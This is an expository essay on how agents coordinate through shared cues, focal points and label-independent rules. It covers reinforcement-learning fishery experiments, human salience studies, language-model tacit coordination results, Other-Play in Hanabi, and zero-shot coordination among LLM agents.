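In the channel game, agents get a clear sign when something has gone wrong. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested a meaningless cue in a harder setting, a simulated fishery with up to 64 agents. At each of up to 500 steps, every agent chose a fishing effort from 0 to 1. It could see only its own last effort, its own last catch and the cue's current value, which cycled through a set of integers in a fixed order. It did not know how many fish were left or what the other agents were doing.

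The catch per unit of effort is proportional to the stock, and the remaining fish then reproduce. Each agent keeps what it catches, but a smaller stock lowers later catches for everyone. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that earned more reward. Each had its own small neural network and was rewarded only for its own catch.

The researchers varied how plentiful the fish were. Above an abundance of 1, the stock survives even if everyone always fishes at full effort. Below about 0.63, full effort by everyone wipes out the fish in a single step. In the main comparison, the cue had as many values as there were agents, and the baseline was a constant input that carried no information.

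| Agents | Abundance | Total catch without cue | Total catch with cue | Steps without cue | Steps with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 160 | 11 | 491 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 200 | 291 | 500 | 500 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 130 | 6 | 474 |
| 32 | 0.4 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 101 | 1,517 | 53 | 500 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 297 | 5,351 | 500 | 500 |

Danassis and colleagues report that the cue raised the total catch by 258 per cent on average, and by 3,306 per cent at most. The average covers 44 combinations of group size (8 to 64 agents) and abundance. It is far above the median gain of about 19 per cent because four combinations account for three quarters of the sum of the percentage gains. In three of those four, the agents without a cue destroyed the fishery, so even a modest catch would have been a huge percentage improvement. In the fourth, with 64 agents and an abundance of 1, the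 stock survived with or without the cue, but without it there were too few fish for anyone to catch much.

With only two agents, the cue sometimes reduced the catch slightly, by 9 per cent at an abundance of 0.5 and by 5 per cent at 0.6. Both differences were statistically significant.

The agents with a cue learned to take turns. In one run with four agents and four cue values, two agents fished at the first and third values and the other two at the second and fourth. In comparable runs without a cue, all four fished all the time at about 40 per cent effort. When two agents had three cue values, each fished at one value and both rested at the third, which gave the fish time to recover. The number of values didn't need to match the number of agents. With 32 agents and moderate scarcity, cues with 16 to 48 values all raised the catch, and those with more values generally raised it more.

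Agents can also fish well without taking turns. By the model's equations, 64 agents at an abundance of 1 could catch about 8,400 in 500 steps if each fished at a constant 68 per cent effort, well above the 5,351 they caught with the cue. A good outcome was therefore possible without the cue, but the cue changed what self-interested agents learned to do, perhaps because an agent that fishes in only some steps has a more visible effect on its own later catches.

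The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from sharing the cue. An agent that remembers only its last step can use a repeating sequence to keep time, which might help it even if no other agent could see the sequence. One way to separate the two effects would be to give each agent its own sequence, with a different random starting point in every run.

When fish were very scarce, the agents destroyed the stock with or without the cue, and larger groups failed even at levels of abundance where smaller groups succeeded. When fish were plentiful, the cue slowed learning by about 14 per cent on average. Success also depended heavily on the learning method. The successful agents used proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much an agent's behaviour can change in a single update. With deep deterministic policy gradient, another common method, the researchers found no policy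 that preserved the fish under any conditions, even with the cue. They suspect that large updates are too dangerous when one bad experiment can wipe out the stock.

### Measuring whether an agent uses a cue

A larger catch doesn't prove that agents are responding to the cue. Danassis and colleagues tested this by changing the cue while holding everything else an agent observed constant. For each of 100 randomly generated observations, they inserted every cue value in turn, sampled 100 actions for each value and sorted the actions into bands of effort. They then calculated the mutual information between cue and action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

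I = Σ p(a, g) · log₂[p(a, g)/(p(a) · p(g))].

Here a is the band of effort and g is the cue value. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the score in bits. An agent that ignores the cue scores 0. If the cue has two equally likely values, an agent that always fishes at one and always rests at the other scores 1 bit, while an agent that fishes three quarters of the time at one and a quarter of the time at the other scores about 0.19 bits.

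Agents relied little on the cue where the fish were too scarce to save. They relied on it most where the fish were scarce but could survive, and less as fish became more plentiful. This fits the pattern in the catches and makes it more likely that the cue was responsible for them.

The score measures how strongly each agent responds to the cue, not whether the agents' responses fit together. Two radios that both transmit in even minutes and stay quiet in odd ones score 1 bit each, and so do two that alternate perfectly. A test for coordination must also measure the agents' joint actions and rewards.

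### Working out which observations are shared

The agents in the channel game and the fishery can assume that everyone sees the cue, but robots that see different parts of a room have to work out which observations they share. Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) developed a method for this in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that agents trained for a common task often ignore useful information, because acting on something their teammates can't see would make their own actions harder to predict.

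Suppose every agent reliably sees whatever is within a certain distance, and all of them know this. If A and B can see each other, each can work out what the other sees, so the objects in view of both are common knowledge between them. For example, if A sees targets 1 and 2 and B sees targets 2 and 3, target 2 is common knowledge between them. An agent C that sees A and B without being seen by either has no common knowledge with them, however much it knows about them.

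In the version for pairs, the agents choose their actions in up to three steps:

1. Using only what the whole group knows in common, every agent computes the same division of the group into pairs.
2. The two members of each pair use what they know in common to choose a joint action, such as "A and B both attack target 2", or decide to act separately.
3. If they decide to act separately, each chooses its own action from everything it has observed.

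Without exchanging messages, each agent runs the same calculation on the same shared information, arrives at the same joint action and carries out its own part. If the calculation requires a random choice, the agents use random numbers generated from a seed they all received in advance, so they all make the same choice, which the radios' private coins could not ensure. The agents can still take different actions, because each already knows which part of the joint action is its own.

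Smaller groups have at least as much in common as the larger groups that contain them, and usually more, so the method has to weigh a group's size against how much its members share. The number of possible pairings also grows quickly, reaching 10,395 for 11 agents. To limit this number, the researchers tried a variant that considers only a random selection of pairings, and it performed only slightly worse.

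If the agents' sensors are noisy, they may disagree about what they know in common and choose different joint actions. The shared seed makes such disagreements less likely but can't rule them out. In a small test game, performance declined gradually as the noise increased. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also report that the method beat two leading alternatives at controlling units in the computer game StarCraft II.

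Much of what the agents see in common isn't strictly an environmental cue, because it includes each other's positions, which result from their own actions. The method would work equally well with a landmark or the weather.

### Giving a team a random signal

A simpler approach is to give every member of a team the same random signal. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this at the start of each game, and each agent learns a policy that depends on the game state and the signal. The signal lets teammates correlate their choices, as the coin does in the channel game.

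A team with a common payoff and enough memory doesn't need a shared cue with no meaning of its own to carry out its best plan, but it may need one if it has an opponent. Suppose two teammates win if they choose the same side and their opponent guesses the other one. If they always go left, an opponent who knows their plan always beats them. If they each toss their own coin to choose, they win a quarter of the time. If they both follow one coin that the opponent can't see, they win half the time.

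*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) finds that teammates in adversarial settings can learn to give a precise meaning to a signal that carries no information at first. The paper also mentions an earlier proposal to encourage coordination by rewarding mutual information between the signal and the team's joint policy. Such a reward could help at the start of training, when no agent has a reason to attend to a signal that the others ignore.

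The signal may also help a team explore while it learns. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of wolves that catch their prey more easily by moving at the same moment than by reacting to one another. Their method gives all the agents the same random variable and adds to the task reward a reward for mutual information between their simultaneous actions, meaning that each agent's action helps predict the others'. Without a shared variable, agents that observe the same state and choose independently would have no such mutual information to increase.

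Because the agents can't calculate this quantity directly, each learns to predict the others' actions from its own, and the accuracy of these predictions gives a lower bound on it. Kim and colleagues report that their method did better than other algorithms on tasks that need close coordination. But agents earn the added reward for any strong connection between their actions, even one that makes two radios collide whenever the coin lands heads, so they still need the task's own reward to learn a useful one.

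### Meeting a stranger

In all of these systems, the agents' rules fit together because the agents learned them together or received them from the same training process, so the rules may be useless with other agents. Suppose many pairs of identical radios have each learned to share a channel by the clock, and in every pair, coin tosses decided which radio got the even minutes and which got the odd ones. If two radios from different pairs meet, for each kind of minute there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one transmits, a 1/4 chance that they collide and a 1/4 chance that neither transmits. On average, they do no better than if they had no clock and each tossed a coin every minute to decide whether to transmit.

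If the two radios keep running the algorithm, they will soon settle on a new arrangement, provided that both follow the same algorithm and they meet often enough to learn. Danassis and colleagues criticise training methods that require the same team to stay together, pointing out that in the real world we cooperate with strangers. But their own agents also learned their turns in fixed groups. A fisher that had learned to go out on the first and third values could not know which values a new group had left free.

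## Which cue another agent is likely to notice

When two radios from different makers first encounter each other, they need to choose the same cue before they can use it to take turns. If A uses the clock and B uses the decimal digits of a share price, neither can predict the other from its own cue. Many cues would work as long as both radios chose the same one, so choosing a cue is a matching game. If each picks at random from the same k cues, they agree with probability 1/k. They can't use another cue to make the choice, because they would first have to agree on that one.

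### Focal points and precedent

People often do much better than 1/k in games like this. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they name the same one. Random choices would match one time in a hundred, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such options focal points, which agents choose because they stand out and each agent expects the others to notice that. The payoff is the same for matching on 100 as on 73, so the players must be using something else, such as 100 being the end of the range.

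The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's idea in his 1969 book *Convention*. For Lewis, an option is salient if it is unique in some respect that people notice, even if it is a bad option. Two friends can meet at the worst café in town as easily as at the best, provided they both know which one it is.

An option can also stand out because it worked last time, which Lewis called precedent. In one of his examples, a town's telephone calls cut off after three minutes. One speaker has to ring back while the other waits, or both will find the line engaged. Once the original caller usually rings back, everyone expects it and has a reason to keep doing it. But two agents can draw different lessons from the same precedent. If two friends met at the station on a wet Monday, then on the next dry Monday one may go to the station because it is Monday, and the other to the park because it is dry.

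What stands out to one agent may not stand out to another. Suppose a birdwatcher and a railway enthusiast lose each other in a park. The heron's nest stands out to her and the miniature railway to him. They miss each other if each goes to their own favourite, or if each goes to the other's. They would do better at the fountain, which neither cares about but both would think of as the obvious place to meet.

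Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) distinguish three kinds of salience in *The Nature of Salience*. An option has primary salience if it comes to my mind first, and secondary salience if I expect it to come to yours first. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would lead us to the same choice if we both used it.

### Variable frame theory

In the 1990s, the economist Michael Bacharach developed variable frame theory, which starts from the fact that an agent can choose only among options it can tell apart. The features an agent notices make up its frame. If ten boxes look alike to an agent, it can only pick one arbitrarily, but if it notices a small mark on one, it can also choose the marked box.

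Suppose two agents win if they take the same box, and each notices the mark with probability v, independently of the other. If A has noticed the mark, it can reason that B will take the marked box if B has noticed it too, and will otherwise pick at random and hit the marked box one time in ten. By choosing the marked box, A therefore matches B with probability

v + (1 − v)/10,

which is 0.55 when v is 0.5. By choosing any other box, A would match with probability (1 − v)/10, or 0.05. The marked box is the better choice however small v is, as long as it isn't zero. The pair's overall chance of success is lower than 0.55, because A may miss the mark as well. It is v² + (1 − v²)/10, or 0.325.

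Now put a dot on one box and a scratch on another, and suppose that each agent notices each of them with probability 0.5. An agent that notices both has no reason to prefer either, so it tosses a coin. If A takes the box with the dot, its chance of a match depends on what B has noticed:

| B notices | Probability | Chance that B takes the box with the dot |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dot | 1/4 | 1 |
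| Only the scratch | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/10 |

The total is 0.40, so the rival mark lowers A's chance of success by 0.15. A shared preference for dots over scratches would raise the total to 0.525, still below 0.55, because B sometimes sees only the scratch. If A has noticed only the dot, it will overestimate its chances because it doesn't know about the scratch.

A second mark also helps, because more agents notice something. When v is 0.5, this exactly offsets the harm, and the pair's overall chance stays at 0.325. When v is 0.9, the second mark cuts the overall chance from 0.83 to 0.49. Rival cues therefore lower the pair's chance most when they are all easy to notice.

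A feature can also be easy to notice but too common to single out one option. Suppose everyone can see that two of ten boxes are red and eight are blue, and one of the blue boxes has a faint mark. Two agents that each pick a red box at random match half the time. If agents that notice the mark pick the marked box, they match with probability v, so picking it is better for them only if v is above 1/2.

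### How people find a focal point

Experiments by Mehta and colleagues confirmed that people can use focal points to match more often than chance. In *Explaining focal points*, Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) later compared two theories of how people do this, using multiple-answer questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues report that there were about 50 participants. Under the "pick" instruction, people just chose an answer. Under "guess", they guessed what a partner would choose, and under "coordinate", they tried to give the same answer as a partner.

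The coordination index measures how well a group does. If mⱼ of the n people in the group choose answer j, the index is

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1)/(n(n − 1)),

which is the probability that two people drawn at random gave the same answer. Multiplying it by the number of possible answers gives the normalised index. This is about 1 if people choose at random, and 5 if there are five possible answers and everyone gives the same one.

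In Nottingham, people averaged 1.20 when picking, 1.98 when guessing and 2.18 when coordinating. In Amsterdam, the averages were 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85. On a question with five answers, a score of 2.18 means that two people match about 44 per cent of the time.

One of the two theories, level-k reasoning, starts with a level-0 player, who chooses without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. In a matching game with equal payoffs, every higher level copies what it expects a level-0 player to choose, so people should make much the same choices when coordinating as when guessing. The Nottingham averages fit this prediction.

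In team reasoning, players instead ask "What should we do?" They look for the rule that would work best if both followed it, and then follow it. The rule may lead to an option that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake, so coordinating can go much better than guessing, as it did in Amsterdam. Aharon and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people in Amsterdam who were told to coordinate moved towards the one option that lacked a feature the others shared. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, note that one city's results mainly supported team reasoning, while the other's mainly supported level-k reasoning.

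Van Elten and Penczynski ran an experiment with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. Each player was a pair of students who wrote messages to persuade each other, and the messages show how they reasoned. In one game, each player chose one of three slices of a pie. Matching on either of two slices paid each player 6, and matching on the third, which had a different colour and position, paid each 5. Players who always choose the odd slice get 5, while players who choose at random between the other two match half the time and average only 3. Players who use team reasoning would therefore choose the odd slice, even though matching on it pays less. One student recommended it because it was distinct. Another dismissed it as unattractive and proposed the slice listed first, arguing that people usually prefer the first option.

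Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with a similar structure, in which two of the three equilibria are equivalent and the third is always best for the team. Players were more likely to reason as a team if the third equilibrium gave them more equal payoffs than the other two, and less likely if both players would earn more at the other two.

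### How small payoff differences weaken a focal point

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to choose between Chicago's Sears Tower and a little-known building. When a match paid both players the same at either building, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the tower, so two people picked at random would match 82 per cent of the time. In another version, a match at the tower paid one player $101 and the other $100, and a match at the little-known building reversed these amounts. Only 60 per cent of 99 people then chose the tower. If both kinds of player chose it equally often, a random pair would match about 52 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. According to the paper's web appendix, the instructions asked people to imagine the game, so the payoffs were hypothetical.

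Van Elten and Penczynski found the same pattern with real money. Players choosing between X and Y often matched when both options paid the same, but often failed to when one player got slightly more from X and the other slightly more from Y. In one version the difference was four cents. With equal payoffs, many players used team reasoning in their messages and started from the label that stood out. With unequal payoffs, most assumed a naive player would choose the larger amount.

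Level-k reasoning predicts that players who make that assumption will often mismatch. Suppose player 1 prefers Y and player 2 prefers X. At level 0 each chooses its own favourite, so they mismatch. At level 1 each chooses the other's favourite, so they mismatch again, and at level 2 each returns to its own. Two players match only if one is at an odd level and the other at an even one. If a fraction f of the population is at an odd level, the probability of a match is 2f(1 − f), which is at most 1/2.

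The players' different preferences act as a role cue, which would help the two radios but makes coordination harder in a matching game. The tower is as famous as before, but each player now has a second feature to consider, and it points them to different buildings.

### Language models

Aharon and colleagues gave the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city, to more than 20 language models. They asked each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random answer orders. Their main comparison used seven models with public weights, from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families.

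When they pooled these models, the models did better than people at picking, but the advantage narrowed for guessing and coordinating. They kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions and fell clearly behind on the Nottingham ones. The normalised index for two of the families, averaged over questions, was:

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
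|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

(The paper's text says that people still beat single families at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham, which doesn't fit the Llama figures.)

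Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families, so mixing families lowers the score. If every model in one family chose Florida and every model in another chose Ontario, each family would score 5 on a question with five answers, but a sample drawn equally from both would score about 2.5.

Sampling one model 90 times also differs from asking many people once, because repeated runs tend to give the same answer, while people with different tastes pick different things. The high scores for picking may therefore show little more than the model's tendency to repeat its answers.

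The models often chose for reasons that wouldn't occur to most people. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to guess a partner's answer mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number. Given a choice of prizes, people who were coordinating overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

Aharon and colleagues used another model to sort the answers by the kind of feature that made them stand out. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B concentrated on central options, such as the middle value of a series, while people used a wider range of features.

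More reasoning didn't help the two GPT-oss models, which the researchers ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and it sometimes lowered their scores. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option in the list. Taking the first option works only if both players see the list in the same order, and the researchers had shuffled it. The rule can still score above chance in this experiment because there were only three orders. If each order began with a different answer, a model that always took the first of five options would score about 1.6.

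A prompt about culture helped much more. It told the model that it was from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner was a person from the same city. It then asked the model to choose what they would both like. One question offered five times of the week, and people mostly chose Saturday night. With the culture prompt, the models chose it nearly every time and scored 4.74 when coordinating. However, the plain prompt had told them that their partner was another language model, so the gain may come partly from the change of partner.

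With the culture prompt, too much knowledge could also mislead a model. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. It also chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red.

Models can coordinate well with each other and still choose differently from people. When another prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, because it was the only one outside the United States. They scored 2.86 when coordinating, almost the same as people's 2.88, but people had mostly chosen Florida.

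Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by adding GPT-oss-120B's answers to people's. With the plain prompt, the combined group's coordination score was 0.54 lower than that of people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced these differences to 0.09 and 0.49.

GPT-oss-120B did better with a cue on a map. In a game on a nine-by-nine board, two players each have a square, and each separately assigns every disk on the board to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. A natural solution is to use distance as a role cue and give each disk to the player whose square is nearer. Pairs of people earned about 51 points together. Replacing one person with GPT-oss-120B raised this to about 61, and replacing one with a simple program that always used the distance rule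 raised it to about 66.

The researchers also asked models to predict where 65 missing hikers had been found. Telling them to look for landmarks and natural routes reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had been found near a prominent feature, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 made that judgment after seeing where each hiker was found, and a search team wouldn't know in advance whether its hiker was near such a feature.

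### Agents with different backgrounds

The simplest explanation for the models' success is that they learned from much the same text and so have the same inclinations. If so, an instruction to coordinate should make little difference to them. On the Nottingham questions, it raised Llama's average by only 0.29 over picking and Qwen's by 0.15, compared with 0.98 for people. This explanation also fits the better results within families and the lack of benefit from more reasoning. If it is right, models should match less often as their training becomes less alike.

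Agents with shared training are likely to notice the same things. In the example of the ten boxes, let w be the probability that B has noticed the mark given that A has. A then matches B with probability w + (1 − w)/10. If two agents each notice half of all marks, independently of each other, w is 0.5. If shared training raises w to 0.9, A's chance of a match is 0.91, and if different backgrounds lower w to 0.2, it is 0.28. A therefore needs to know how much B's attention overlaps with its own, which it can't learn from how often it notices marks itself.

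Level-k reasoning lets agents with different backgrounds match if one correctly predicts the other's first inclination and the other doesn't try to adapt. If both adapt, they miss each other, as when the birdwatcher goes to the railway and the railway enthusiast goes to the heron's nest. In *Coordination and Sophistication*, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022) tested a related prediction in a game where two players want to match but prefer different options. They labelled people by their scores on a test of strategic reasoning. High scorers accepted the other player's preferred option more often when paired with low scorers than with each other. Pairs with different labels also matched more often, usually on the low scorer's favourite. A known difference between agents can therefore help them match if both understand which of them will adapt.

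Team reasoning predicts that agents will set their own inclinations aside and look for a feature that both can recognise. This should work for agents with different backgrounds when only one option stands out, but it can fail when more than one does, as in the prize question. Money stands out as the most useful prize, but models told to look for the odd one out chose "win nothing", the only option that isn't a prize. Both answers are unique in some respect, so the agents also need to agree on which respect matters.

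Culture can also affect which cue a person is likely to notice. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran online experiments with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Their game had two equilibria with very unequal payoffs and a third with equal payoffs but a slightly lower total, so players could reasonably disagree about whether to favor equality or the higher total.

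Team reasoning explains some human choices well, especially when payoffs are equal, but the evidence that language models use it is weak. Their choices seem to come more from shared habits, which a prompt can redirect if it describes the partner accurately. Models from different families at least share a language, so the meaning of an option's name may give them a common cue, unless someone replaces the names with arbitrary symbols.

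## Cues that survive a change of labels

If two agents each see n options in their own random order and both take the first, they match with probability 1/n, no better than choosing at random. Alphabetical order fails in the same way when the agents have different names for the options. Agents that can't rely on shared names need a rule that gives the same result after any relabelling. A relabelling changes the names or order of actions, observations or players but keeps the structure of the game the same.

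### Symmetries of a game

Some relabellings turn a game into itself. In the left-right game, swapping the names "left" and "right" for both agents leaves every payoff where it was. A relabelling of this kind is a symmetry of the game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define symmetries for games that unfold over time. Let φ rename the states, actions and observations one for one. Then φ is a symmetry if

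P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

where s is the current state, a the agents' joint action and s′ the next state, and if the rewards and the chances of each observation also stay the same under the new names. One of their examples is a robot that has to reach the middle of a room. Flipping the map from top to bottom makes no difference to the task, provided that "up" and "down" swap as well.

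Agents without shared names for their options cannot distinguish two options that a symmetry of the game swaps. They can both find an option from the structure of the game alone if every symmetry leaves it in place. Most human focal points do not meet this condition. A famous building, for example, stands out because of what people know about it, not because of the payoffs.

The values of a cue must also survive a change of labels. Suppose two agents, A and B, see the same coin but have no shared names for its faces. If the coin is fair, they can't both adopt the rule "go left on heads", because A's heads may be B's tails. If it lands on one face seven times in ten, both can identify the more common face. But this doesn't help them in the left-right game if they have no shared names for the two sides, because the actions have to be distinguishable too.

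### Using past rounds to tell options apart

Agents that play a game repeatedly can create distinctions that the game lacks. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller, 1990) develops this idea for players who repeat a matching game without a common language for their actions. Once two players have matched by chance, the action they matched on is different from all the others, and both can return to it.

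Even a mismatch can help players coordinate in the next round. Suppose two players each pull one of three identical levers, score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and then see which levers they pulled. They match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they don't, exactly one lever is untouched, so both can pull it and match for certain in the second round. Their expected total over two rounds is 4/3. With only two levers, they are more likely to match at first, but a mismatch leaves no untouched lever and they must choose at random again, so their expected total is 5/4. The third lever therefore raises their expected total even though it makes a first-round match less likely.

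Learning from past rounds in this way requires at least one round in which the agents can afford to fail.

### Other-Play

Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest expected score, J(π₁, π₂), where a policy is a rule that maps everything an agent has seen and done to its next action. The agents learn alongside the partners they will have later, so their policies often fail with strangers. This failure shows up only in cross-play, a test that pairs agents developed independently.

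Hu and colleagues proposed a different objective, which they call Other-Play. It looks for the policies that maximise

the average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

An agent scores well only if it can coordinate with a partner whose policy has been randomly relabelled. To train for this, the researchers give each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode and otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning.

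In the simplest example, two strangers choose among ten levers and win only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1, they can expect no more than 1/10. If one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1, self-play settles on one of the nine and scores a perfect 1 in training. But those nine levers can be rearranged without changing the game, so a random relabelling spreads the partner's choice evenly across them, and the expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. Such a relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same, so a pair that pulls it gets 0.9 for certain. That lever would remain the better choice even if it paid only 0.12.

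This choice is good only if the partner reasons in a similar way. With a partner trained by self-play, the odd lever earns no reward, while a random choice among the other nine succeeds one time in nine. If a fraction f of the strangers use Other-Play and the rest were trained by self-play, the odd lever has an expected reward of 0.9f and a random choice among the other nine has an expected reward of (1 − f)/9. The odd lever is better when f exceeds about 11 per cent, so the agent doesn't need much confidence that its partner uses Other-Play.

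Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give limited hints about colour and rank, and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Renaming the five colours does not change the game, so there are 5! = 120 symmetries. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods. In two of the methods, agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

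| Training | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods, which look alike when agents play with their training partners, look very different when agents play with partners they did not train with. In one pair of self-play agents, the first hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard a card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play a different card. The prediction task helped even more than Other-Play, so arbitrary colour codes were only part of the problem.

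Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. People do share names for colours, so the Other-Play agent may have helped them mainly by avoiding obscure codes.

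Other-Play did not remove every obscure code. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner "play your fifth card". This rule treats all colours alike, so relabelling them doesn't change it, but a stranger has no way to guess it.

### Several equally good rules

A rule can thus be independent of labels and still be arbitrary. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use this to make a precise objection to Other-Play in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They describe a game between designers who agree on a learning algorithm but share no labels. Each designer receives the same problem under a different random relabelling, trains a whole team on it and keeps one member. The chosen members then play together. Hu and colleagues' proof that Other-Play is the best algorithm for this setting assumes that only one policy achieves the highest Other-Play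 score.

The counterexample has two levers and two rounds. Each round pays 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and the players see each other's first choice before making their second. In the first round they can only choose at random, which is worth 0 on average. After a mismatch they have to choose at random again. After a match, both can repeat their choice or both can switch to the other lever, and either rule guarantees a second match. Each rule therefore has an expected total of

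0 + ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

No label-free policy does better, so Other-Play may find either rule. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they mismatch after every initial match, and their expected score is −½. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game, both rules appeared about equally often. With an equal split, random pairs average 0, the same as if they had ignored the first round.

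Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function, which ranks the best policies in a way that doesn't depend on labels. For example, it could choose repeating because a player's actions are then more alike from round to round. In their experiments, they scored up to 32 trained policies with a neural network that had fixed random weights, and kept the highest-scoring one. Agents from separate training runs then coordinated almost perfectly. They also prove that Other-Play with such a function is optimal in the designers' game.

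They are not satisfied with this result, because designers who agree on the weights of a random network are still agreeing on an arbitrary convention, which the problem was supposed to rule out. Repeating a successful choice seems different, because people who had never discussed the game would probably do it too. But mathematically, a preference for repetition and a random network are equally good ways to break the tie.

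A role cue can lead to the same problem in a second game. Two players again try to match levers, but one of them also has an unrelated task in the final round. This difference lets one player switch levers after a mismatch while the other stays. But the rule that the player with the extra task switches is exactly as good as the reverse rule, much as a rule that intruders win would work as well as one that owners win in the Hawk-Dove game. Treutlein and colleagues think tossing coins would be more sensible here. No algorithm that is optimal under the formal definition would do so, because a fixed assignment of roles scores higher when everyone uses the same one.

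They therefore suggest a looser version of the problem, in which designers may agree on general ideas but not on random seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Networks that respect symmetries

Other-Play encourages an agent to respect symmetries but doesn't guarantee that it will. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues build this property into the neural network in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022). A network is equivariant if relabelling its input relabels its output in the same way. If an equivariant agent would hint red in some Hanabi position, it would hint blue in the same position with red and blue swapped.

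Any network can be made equivariant by averaging. For an input x and a set G of symmetries, the averaged network computes

(1/|G|) · Σ K⁻¹ψ(Lx),

where ψ is the original network, L relabels the input, K relabels the output in the same way, and the sum runs over the symmetries in G. In the lever game, this gives the nine equal levers equal probabilities whatever the network preferred before, so training has to favour the 0.9 lever to raise the score. The averaging can also be applied to an agent after training.

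Using all 120 colour symmetries of Hanabi would have been slow, so Muglich and colleagues used sets of five and ten. Their agents averaged 15.45 and 16.08 in cross-play, compared with 15.32 for Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents. They lost all their lives in 24 and 20 per cent of games, down from 31 per cent. The improvement in score is at best about the size of its standard error, but Muglich and colleagues used far fewer symmetries than Other-Play did.

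Equivariance alone doesn't make an agent good at coordination. Muglich and colleagues point out that an agent acting entirely at random is also equivariant. Equivariance also doesn't determine whether agents should repeat or switch in the two-round lever game, because both strategies respect the symmetry between the levers.

### Language models and the Cat and Dog game

Agents that read a game's description in words see labels, whether or not the labels are useful. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do with these labels. Some agents read the rules and chose one action at a time. Others wrote a program for both roles, and the researchers paired the first player from one program with the second player from another. They instructed the models to aim for good results with independently developed partners.

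Much of the study uses a small game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both for free. She can also remove the wall for 5, so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. (The light is a message and not an environmental cue, but Alice and Bob need a shared rule for it just as two radios need one for a clock.)

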